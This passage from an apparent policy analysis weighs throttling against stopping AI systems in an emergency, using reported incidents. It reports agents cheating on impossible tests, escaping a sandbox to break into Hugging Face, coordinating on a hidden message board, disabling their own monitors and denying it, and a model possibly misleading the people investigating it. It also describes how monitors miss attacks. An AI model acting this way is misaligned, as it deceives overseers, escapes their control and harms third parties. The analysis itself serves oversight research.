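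If the system has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. They suggest research into turning off parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyberweapons. Using these would do enormous damage, which is a good reason to act while the system is still in a few known buildings.

None of the emergency measures slows the AI system itself. The circuit breakers come closest, but they act on the markets and networks that the system uses. In the freight example, an exchange that paused all bookings for six hours would slow every agent, whichever company's model it ran on.

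Barnett and colleagues also rated how ready each control was. They saw no technological obstacle to controls on a whole data centre, such as kill switches for its chips, but they gave their lowest rating to restrictions built into chips or imposed through software. A government that had to act soon would therefore find it easier to arrange to shut chips down than to slow them by a chosen amount. The Princeton design for an on-chip throttle came a year later and exists only in simulation.

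### Automatic shutdown at OpenAI

Human decisions can be slow even when the company running the system is also the one investigating it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an agent reached the internet from a closed training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI is trying to avoid such delays by making a stop the default.

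Under rules OpenAI announced in August, automated monitors must alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

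In November OpenAI described Control Room, its mechanism for stopping research jobs. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, every job has an identification number, which it sends with each request for a model's output. The software running the model checks with Control Room before answering. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, Control Room refuses the request. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, every request is refused until it is working again.

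The stop takes at most 35 seconds, because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the traffic. One copy of GPT-6 Astra could write about 2,500 tokens in that time. A company that can stop a job this quickly can then investigate for as long as it likes. For research jobs, that gives people more time than any throttle would, and it only delays some work.

Control Room could also use the same check to throttle a system by approving only one request in ten, though OpenAI has described only pausing and stopping jobs. Throttling might be more useful for customers' agents, which can do damage if stopped abruptly. The 30-minute rule covers training runs and tests, and Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, so neither would have stopped a few hundred freight companies' agents.

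Any automatic stop depends on the monitor that triggers it. Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, and Axios reported that the monitor caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, but it reached that conclusion after it knew what to look for.

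Agents can also interfere with the monitor. On 3 October an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the security team after someone told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off. It doesn't know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

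OpenAI could address some of this by extending the rule it applies to Control Room, so that a job gets no more output if its monitor goes silent. That would not help when the monitor is running but fails to recognise an attack. A standing cap might, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

### Who should be able to order it

Some critics accept companies stopping their own systems but oppose the government ordering it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thinks it very unlikely that officials could use the AI Kill Switch Act to resolve a cyber intrusion immediately, and expects them to misuse it or create new problems. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says companies might treat the legal minimum as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better. He also fears that strict American rules would give Chinese developers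 an advantage, as he thinks happened with commercial drones.

Thierer also worries about abuse. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for emergencies in 2010, and its supporters gave up partly because it would have concentrated control over speech in the government. He sees a similar danger in a switch for AI, which is also an information technology.

A power to slow may be easier to abuse than a power to stop. If officials shut down a popular AI service, users will notice within minutes, but officials could make a company's product a little slower than its rivals' for weeks without much publicity. Under the draft Act, a company that asks the secretary to reconsider an order could wait five days for an answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The draft requires the secretary to consider whether measures such as throttling could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing the rules,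 but the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The House draft partly answers the first and last of these questions by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security and listing four kinds of incident. It is much less specific about what an order should cover, and it gives no guidance on how large a slowdown should be or how long it should last.

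The government has already used an export control order, under a law meant for something else, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and British customers lost access without warning, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. Supporters of the Act can fairly argue that officials will intervene anyway, and that a law with milder options is better than improvising with export rules. But the episode also supports Thierer, because an order aimed at some users cut off all of them.

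On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom set up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and told it to consider a kill switch, as The Indian Express reported in *What is a kill switch* (2026). About two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required one.

### Running on, slowing and stopping compared

A simple calculation shows when slowing would be the best choice. Every number in it is illustrative. Let *P* be the probability that an alarm is real, and suppose that a real cascade does 100 units of damage if nobody interferes. Stopping the system costs 10 and prevents all of the damage. Slowing it costs 2 and cuts the damage to a fifth. The expected losses are:

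- Running on: 100*P*
- Slowing: 20*P* + 2
- Stopping: 10

| Probability that the alarm is real | Running on | Slowing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 40% | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 80 | 18 | 10 |

Slowing is better than running at full speed when 20*P* + 2 is less than 100*P*, which means *P* is above 2.5%. It is better than stopping when 20*P* + 2 is less than 10, which means *P* is below 40%. Between those values slowing is the best of the three options, and its advantage over the next-best option is largest at 10%, where running at full speed and stopping are equally bad.

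The 20 has to include every loss after the slowdown begins. If investigators confirm the alarm and then stop the system, the stop accounts for 10, leaving only 10 for damage in the meantime. The figure therefore assumes that people use the extra time well. If a throttle doesn't reduce the damage at all, the expected loss from slowing is 100*P* + 2, which is worse than continuing at full speed at any probability.

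The objections change the numbers in different ways:

| What happens | Loss from slowing | Slowing is best when *P* is |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 20*P* + 2 | 2.5% to 40% |
| The system uses its tokens well, so the throttle only halves the damage | 50*P* + 2 | 4% to 16% |
| Half the damage moves out of reach during the slowdown | 60*P* + 2 | 5% to 13% |
| Half the damage was already out of reach at the alarm | 60*P* + 2 | 5% to 80% |
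| The system waits, so the throttle has to stay on four times as long | 20*P* + 8 | Never |
| There is a one-in-four chance that the slowdown provokes the full damage at once | 40*P* + 2 | 3.3% to 20% |

Escape can strengthen or weaken the case for slowing, depending on when it happens. If the system escaped before anyone responded, and half the damage can no longer be prevented, the expected loss from stopping rises to 50*P* + 10, and slowing becomes the better choice over a wider range of *P*. If the system uses the slowdown to escape, a prompt stop would have prevented the escape, and that range shrinks to a few percentage points.

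Slowing here costs a fifth as much as stopping, so, as with the $10 million speed cap earlier, it has to prevent more than a fifth of the damage. Waiting is so effective against slowing because the longer slowdown costs 8, four-fifths as much as a stop, and prevents exactly four-fifths of the damage, when it would have to prevent more.

The worry about half measures is that people will choose badly, and it doesn't change the formulas. At a probability of 80%, the loss is 18 if managers slow the system, 10 if they stop it and 80 if they do nothing. With these numbers, a throttle does more good than harm unless managers use it in place of a stop nearly eight times as often as they use it in place of doing nothing.

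The cost of stopping matters as much as any of the objections. Under the original assumptions, slowing is never the best choice if a stop costs less than 2.5, as may well be the case for a research job that can resume the next morning. If a stop costs 30 because hospitals and power companies depend on the system, slowing is better than stopping even if the alarm is certain to be real.

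## Would people notice and decide in the time gained?

Extra hours are useful only if people notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best case for checking each step. Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published chronologies, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what those records contain. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

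The agents were working through ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran them in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, which eventually led them to Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to contain test solutions. The case is therefore a poor guide to how bad a cascade could get, but it is still good evidence of how quickly people respond.

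### The chronology

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's report. The time of the last recorded action comes from Hugging Face.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on the internal server that supplies them with software |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices around this time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
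| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that OpenAI does not need to stop the run |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload the server; OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the server and fixes the flaw |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract confidential data from a Hugging Face production server |
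| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command on one of these servers |
| 12 July, early | Agents have administrator access to several clusters of servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
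| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same incident |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model involved |

OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrator access across several clusters.

### Noticing

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before the break-in around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The June alert came two weeks before agents first took data from Hugging Face, which is more time than most emergency throttles could gain. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted an earlier response.

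After the tests resumed on 7 July, the next alert that OpenAI describes came on 19 July, six days after the agents lost their access to Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore could not have used an emergency throttle to protect Hugging Face that week. Hugging Face got its own alarm early enough to cut the agents off, but it couldn't slow the models because it wasn't running them.

Hugging Face's alarm was not especially fast either. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system for sorting security alerts connected the separate signs and flagged the break-in. Several other security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody raised the priority of those signs while it was going on, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze.

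The agents broke in on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut them off on the Monday. It has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends. A slowdown that stretched a crisis from Saturday night to Monday morning could therefore help more than one that gained the same number of hours midweek.

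### How slow the agents would have had to run

OpenAI's alert came 188 hours after the agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. They spread across the clusters in at most 13 hours, so making the spread last until the alert would have required a stretch factor *S* of about 15. By the formula for *S*, if the agents spent half their time generating tokens, they would have had to generate them about 29 times slower. A model that normally produces 60 tokens a second would have produced about two.

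Nobody has published the agents' inference share (*f*), so the table gives the required slowdown for three possible values.

| What the spread would have had to outlast | Hours after the first command | *S* | Slowdown if *f* = 0.9 | Slowdown if *f* = 0.5 | Slowdown if *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face cuts off access | 46 | 3.5 | 4 times | 6 times | 26 times |
| OpenAI's alert | 188 | 15 | 17 times | 29 times | 141 times |
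| OpenAI stops the main model | about 320 | 25 | 28 times | 49 times | 241 times |

The required stretch factors may be higher. According to noze, a single stolen credential gave access to several clusters at 22:43 on 11 July, less than seven hours after the first command. Measuring to that point roughly doubles the factors.

These throttles would also have had to start on the afternoon of 11 July, when nobody at OpenAI knew that anything was wrong. Only a standing cap would already have been in force, and it would have slowed everything since the tests resumed. The agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had access to several clusters about 101 hours later. OpenAI's alert came 276 hours after they got back online. Delaying the cluster access until the alert would have taken an *S* of only 2.7, which at *f* = 0.5 means running inference 4.5 times slower, at about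 13 tokens a second instead of 60. Many companies could accept that speed for a risky test.

However, this assumes that the alert would still have come on 19 July. The agents triggered it by tampering with OpenAI's systems, and slower agents would presumably have done so later. If every step had taken 2.7 times as long, the alert would have come in early August, still after the break-in.

A standing cap gains time only relative to events with fixed dates, such as staff returning on Monday or a scheduled audit, and to people's work after an alarm. Hugging Face's response may have depended partly on the calendar. If its staff would have found the agents that Monday regardless of how much the agents had done, a sixfold cap might have confined the agents to a few servers. If its alarm depended on how much suspicious activity had built up, the cap would have delayed the alarm too.

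Slowing agents can even remove a warning. OpenAI discovered the June takeover because the agents created so much traffic that the server failed late on 4 July. If the agents had run at a tenth of the speed, the server might have kept working, and they might have kept their administrator access for much longer.

### Understanding

The responders on 27 June traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. But on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or that communication between the agents mattered. They treated the takeover as a server flaw and fixed it.

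Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues traced started at about 21:00 on 7 July, though others may have started earlier. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents were on the public internet by 00:06 the next morning.

This counts against the view that people mainly need more time. OpenAI had taken the server offline and paused some tests, so it had as much time as a throttle would have given it, and it chose to resume after about two days. The information its leaders were missing was already inside the company. A throttle would have given them longer to work from the same incomplete account, unless somebody used the time to ask the June responders what they had found.

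The next failure of understanding was between companies. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's report dates this to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, puts it on 16 July. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which model was behind the agent.

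On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in, and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. After the companies shared their findings, they worked out in less than a day what neither had been able to work out alone in a week.

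An official with emergency powers would also have been stuck that week, because an order under the draft AI Kill Switch Act would have to name a company, and nobody could have told the Secretary of Homeland Security which one. Slowing every company's models would have avoided the need to pick one, but at great cost, and it would have slowed the people investigating the attack.

### Deciding

The advice on 27 June is a fair test of whether people who hesitate to use a severe measure would use a mild one. The staff had an alarm and roughly the right explanation, and they still let the run continue.

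OpenAI's staff may have found the activity worrying, but not enough to stop an expensive test, in which case a speed cap might have appealed to them. Or they may have seen the agents breaking into systems and concluded that nothing much was wrong, because the test involved doing that. OpenAI hasn't published their reasoning, but the second explanation seems more likely. The run served no customers, and OpenAI could have restarted it the next day. When OpenAI found the takeover a week later, it took the server offline the same day. The cost of stopping probably didn't hold the staff back, so a cheaper option probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

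It's unclear what slowing the run would have achieved. A temporary cap on the June run would have ended with that run, and the July tests were new runs on a rebuilt server. If the cap had also prevented the outage on 4 July, OpenAI might have learned about the takeover later than it did.

OpenAI's August rule, which makes a pause the default, would probably have made more difference. The responders had confirmed that the June alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically when the people it pages don't respond, and it plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

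Agreeing on warning levels beforehand can also make early action easier. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, people see worrying behaviour only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point to the same kind of behaviour. Level 4 includes measurable harm, or evidence that a system is strategically hiding what it does.

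The levels were designed for tracking AI systems in general, so applying them to a single incident is a stretch. Still, on 27 June the agents were inside a test environment, which would make the incident Level 1, the lowest level above normal. Somebody who also knew about the events of 26 May could have argued for Level 2. Two weeks later, agents from the same set of tests were inside another company's servers. Because the scale treats testing as the least worrying setting, it would have given OpenAI little reason to slow the agents, even though OpenAI had removed the safeguards in those tests.

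Officials may need longer than engineers to reach a decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, report that its two tabletop exercises on a loss of control of AI revealed a gap in knowledge about the consequences. A government that first has to learn what a loss of control is will use up much of any time gained by slowing inference.

### Carrying out

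The alert on 19 July is the only point in the chronology where an emergency throttle could clearly have prevented something. It came at 12:03 and was about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine outside their test environment, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

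The agents therefore needed 160 minutes after the alert to reach the secrets, and the responders needed 334 minutes to begin stopping them. A throttle at 12:03 with a stretch factor above 2.1 would have let the responders begin before the agents reached the secrets. This would have required slowing inference by a factor of a little over three at *f* = 0.5, or about 12 at *f* = 0.1.

The responders didn't yet know which agents were responsible, because they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. They would therefore have had to slow all the research agents, which would have inconvenienced few people on a Sunday. Pausing them all would have protected the secrets more reliably. If OpenAI had applied its August rule to this alert, it would have paused the activity by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets.

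Finding everything that had to stop took much longer. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job using the family of models involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down a version it had missed, which was handling little traffic. An operator who wants to slow a model also needs a complete list of where it is running. OpenAI's Control Room should now shorten this step for research jobs.

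### Detection lags in other incidents

The same few months produced several other gaps between an agent's first unauthorised act and a human response:

| Incident | First unauthorised act | Human response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange notes during training | 12 May | An internal team notices around 26 May | About two weeks |
| First takeover of OpenAI's software server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; staff recognise the takeover on 5 July | About a day to the alert, nine days to recognition |
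| Second takeover of the rebuilt server | 13 July | Alert on 19 July | Six days |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | April or later | Anthropic discloses it on 30 July | Up to four months |

Anthropic's figure, from a July report by Anadolu, is an upper limit because a company may know about an incident for some time before announcing it. Meta has also said that one or more of its models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which does not report when Meta found out.

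An emergency throttle would have done little in most of these cases, because people took days or weeks to notice and the agents needed only hours. In the first takeover, by contrast, the alert came quickly, but people then went eight days without recognising what they had found. A throttle would have added to the time they had to respond, which was already sufficient.

A throttle is more useful where people notice quickly but need a few hours to work out what to stop. The agent that Stan described, which ran for two and a half hours after it reached the internet, may have been such a case. Suppose OpenAI noticed it after 30 minutes and needed two more hours to identify and stop it. With a tenfold slowdown and *f* = 0.5, the agent would have done about 22 minutes' worth of work in those two hours. An emergency throttle becomes more useful as companies get better at noticing, until they can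 also stop the right job within a minute.

### The people investigating need inference too

Many defenders now use the same kind of AI models that run the agents they are chasing. Hugging Face's first alarm came from a language model that sorted its security alerts. The company then had to make sense of about 17,600 recorded actions, 7,677 of them from 11 July alone, and it was not practical to go through them by hand. Hugging Face says that using AI agents to read the logs let it do in hours what would usually have taken days.

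The agents had also disguised much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and Hugging Face found the rest once it could decode the messages. Hugging Face confirms in its own timeline that it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, for most of the decoding. It had first tried American models through their makers' services, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack code because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

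The outside investigators needed far more computing. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI to run models. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. A tenfold throttle would have cut that final limit back to 40 million.

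Wijk and colleagues say they couldn't have done a comparable investigation in the time available without AI. Their work began in late July, after the danger had passed, so a short throttle earlier that month would not have affected it. But people who needed a similar understanding during a cascade would need a similar amount of inference within hours.

The AI also made mistakes that took them some time to find. Their agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only parts of it. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Slowing such agents while people check their work delays the work less than it seems, because people are often the bottleneck.

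Whether a throttle on everyone helps depends on who has more inference to do. Suppose an attack takes *T*ₐ hours, of which a share *f*ₐ is inference, and the investigation takes *T*ᵢ hours, of which a share *f*ᵢ is inference. Making all token generation *k* times slower changes the investigators' lead by

(*k* − 1)(*f*ₐ*T*ₐ − *f*ᵢ*T*ᵢ) hours.

The lead grows only if the attack involves more hours of inference than the investigation. In the illustrative table below, the attack takes 13 hours, the investigation takes six hours with an inference share of 0.8, and the throttle makes token generation ten times slower. A negative number means the attack finishes first.

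| Inference share of the attack | Lead with no throttle | Lead if everyone is slower | Lead if only the attacker is slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 hours | 22 hours | 66 hours |
| 0.2 | 7 hours | −13 hours | 30 hours |

A throttle barely slows an attack that spends most of its time waiting for other computers, but it slows investigators reading millions of tokens of logs by nearly the full factor. In the second row, the investigators finish well before the attack without a throttle, but after it when everyone is throttled.

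One offsetting effect is that slower agents write less, so the people and monitors following them have less new material to read. But slowing the agents doesn't shorten the logs from before the alarm, which an investigator has to read first.

### Exempting defenders

The obvious remedy is to keep defenders at full speed, much as O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company exempting emergency services. This works best when the operator knows which jobs to slow. On 19 July, OpenAI could slow or stop its own tests without affecting anyone else's service. A provider that can't identify the source would have to slow everyone and keep a list of exceptions.

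Attackers would have good reason to look for accounts that are exempt from the slowdown. By 12 July the agents had taken dozens of other companies' API keys from Hugging Face's systems. If one of those keys had belonged to an exempt security team, the agents could have used it to run at full speed. An exemption is much safer if it works only from machines the defenders control and the provider monitors each exempt account's usage.

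Using AI to analyze an attack can also mean relying on a model that took part in it. Wijk and colleagues did their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the two models in the attack, though the other did most of the damage. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. They noticed no specific case of lying but couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. In an emergency, defenders might do better to use another developer's model, which would be less likely to share the fault behind the cascade.

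Defenders need providers to allow their work as well as run it at full speed. Wijk and colleagues ran into OpenAI's safeguards against hacking and called removing them crucial. A provider that wanted to help in an emergency would have to approve defenders in advance for both full speed and looser safeguards, a combination an attacker would also want.

Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. A defender who did this could keep working if AI providers throttled their services. It would not get around limits built into the chips, such as those Ma and colleagues propose, unless the defender's chips were exempt. The advice also favours companies that own enough hardware. A hospital or a small freight firm caught in a cascade would probably depend on a hosted model, and would be requesting an exemption at the same time as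 everyone else.

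## How much computation harmful actions need

Preparing a harmful action often takes far more tokens than carrying it out. Skeptics who argue that doing harm takes very few tokens are right about the final act, since an agent can make a payment or delete a database with one short command. Running the agent ten times slower would delay that command by less than a minute. But before sending it, the agent usually has to find out which command will work and gain the access it needs. In tests from 2025 and 2026, this preparation often took tens of millions of tokens.

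### From one command to weeks of work

Most of the measurements come from hacking tests, where it is easy to check whether an agent succeeded. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, made many of them. The table lists its results alongside an illustrative single command, a test by Anthropic researchers, and a harmless software project, included to show how much computation weeks of work can take.

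| Act | What it took |
|---|---|
| Sending one command, payment or message | About 300 tokens and 4 seconds (illustrative) |
| Finding one new flaw in a smart contract | $1,738, spent checking about 1,400 contracts |
| Taking over a simulated network with no defenders | At least 30 million tokens |
| Taking over a simulated network with strong protections | 73 million tokens, $168 and 15.4 hours |
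| Rebuilding existing software from scratch, weeks of work for an engineer | Up to 1 billion tokens |

The token counts for the two networks include what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work at almost every step. One copy writing 71 tokens a second, the speed of GPT-6 Astra, could produce at most 4 million tokens in 15.4 hours. If a single copy did the work at about that speed, it read nearly all of the 73 million tokens rather than writing them. The totals overstate the computation because AI companies can store much of what a model has already read, and rereading it then takes little computation.

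AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. These are rough orders of magnitude, and they rise faster than the curve AISI fitted to its data on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Under that curve, a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task also rose with task length, so AISI thinks each task requires a minimum number of tokens, which may fall as models improve.

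An agent that already has the access it needs can skip most of this work. In the freight example, the agents were allowed to book trucks, so a false booking took no more computation than an honest one. At 300 tokens a booking, one copy writing 71 tokens a second could make about 850 false bookings an hour, and a copy running at a tenth of that speed could make 85. A throttle would make a real difference in this case because the harm builds up over many small acts, but it would make almost no difference if a single payment could empty an account.

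### Finding a flaw

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically, so a flaw in one can let an attacker steal money immediately. Researchers on an Anthropic fellowship had AI agents search 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, found two flaws and wrote attacks that would have stolen $3,694. The researchers ran the attacks only in simulation.

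The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract, according to CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security*. That is $1,738 for each flaw, with an average profit of $109. If every contract cost about the same to check, more than 99.9% of the budget was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing. Carrying out the theft would have cost almost nothing by comparison, so slowing inference before the search would delay the theft far more than slowing it afterward.

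The small profit is not very reassuring, because the same project also tested agents on contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended, and three models together produced attacks worth $4.6 million. CryptoSlate also points out that an attacker could save money by first picking out contracts that hold a lot of money or that nobody has audited. This would use fewer tokens, so it would also save time.

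A speed cap alone would do little against this kind of search, because checking one contract doesn't depend on the result of checking another. An attacker could give each contract to a separate copy of the model and finish the whole search in the time the slowest check takes.

### Breaking into a network

An intrusion is harder to divide up, since an agent usually has to get into one machine before it can try the next. AISI's simulated network The Last Ones has about 20 machines and an attack route of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the route on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

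In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. With 100 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The network had no defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

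AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to pass it. The test simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has many of the protections a careful company would use. AISI planted no attack route in it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

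| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded every time | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every run it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

The figures in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no person or AI system was responding to the attack. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI intended. Attacking a well-defended company would probably take more tokens. However, AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

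If the agents spent nearly all their time on inference, a tenfold slowdown from the beginning would have stretched GPT-6.2 Astra's median run to more than six days. The same slowdown just before the last command would have added under a minute. So the value of slowing inference during an intrusion depends mostly on how much of the work is left when the slowdown starts.

Almost any criminal group can afford $168, and a misaligned agent running on its developer's own computers might pay nothing. In these tests, the time required is therefore the only thing a throttle could increase enough to stop anyone.

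### Most attempts fail

Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the July attack failed, but the rest were enough for the agents to break in (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

A throttle should help most against this kind of trial and error. If an attack needs *n* successful actions and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the agents need *n*/*q* attempts on average. The illustrative table is for an attack that needs 20 successful actions, and it uses the agents' combined pace on 11 July of about one action every 11 seconds.

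| Share of attempts that succeed | Attempts needed | Time at full speed | Time if each attempt takes ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 3 hours | 31 hours |
| 10% | 200 | 37 minutes | 6 hours |
| 100% (the agents already know the route) | 20 | 4 minutes | 37 minutes |

A better model succeeds in more of its attempts, and one that raised the success rate from 2% to 20% would cancel a tenfold slowdown. Agents that share what they learn also need fewer attempts, because a route that took one agent a thousand attempts to find takes the next agent only 20. OpenAI's agents had a message board for sharing what they learned.

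Nobody has published how many tokens the failed attempts used. They could have been short, with most of the tokens going to the reasoning that led to the successful ones. Even so, Hugging Face thinks speed is part of what makes AI attackers different. It says they can test more routes, replace failed ones faster, and leave defenders more evidence to interpret. Throttling inference would slow the replacement of failed routes.

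The incident also shows that the last step of a harmful action can take little computation. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services was a rehearsal, which asks the service to simulate the action without carrying it out. The agents had therefore already worked out the commands. Sending one for real would have taken about as many tokens as the rehearsal, and no throttle would have given anyone time to prevent it.

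### What a smaller budget costs a capable system

A throttle limits the total number of tokens an agent can use only if people eventually stop the agent. The limit is then its hourly rate multiplied by the hours they take to stop it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 4.7 million tokens an hour. The table shows how many tokens it could use at a tenth of that rate, counting from the start of the attack. I estimate that the fastest run used 22 million tokens, based on its lower cost.

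| Time until people stop the agent | Tokens it could use | Results within that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 11 million | None of those below |
| 48 hours | 23 million | The fastest Zero Energy run |
| 72 hours | 34 million | Also the smallest budget that was enough for The Last Ones |
| 7 days | 80 million | Also the median Zero Energy run |

People would therefore have a good chance of stopping an intrusion like these if they responded within a day, but might not if they needed three. An attacker running a dozen copies would need only one to succeed, so the fastest run is a better guide than the median to how long responders have.

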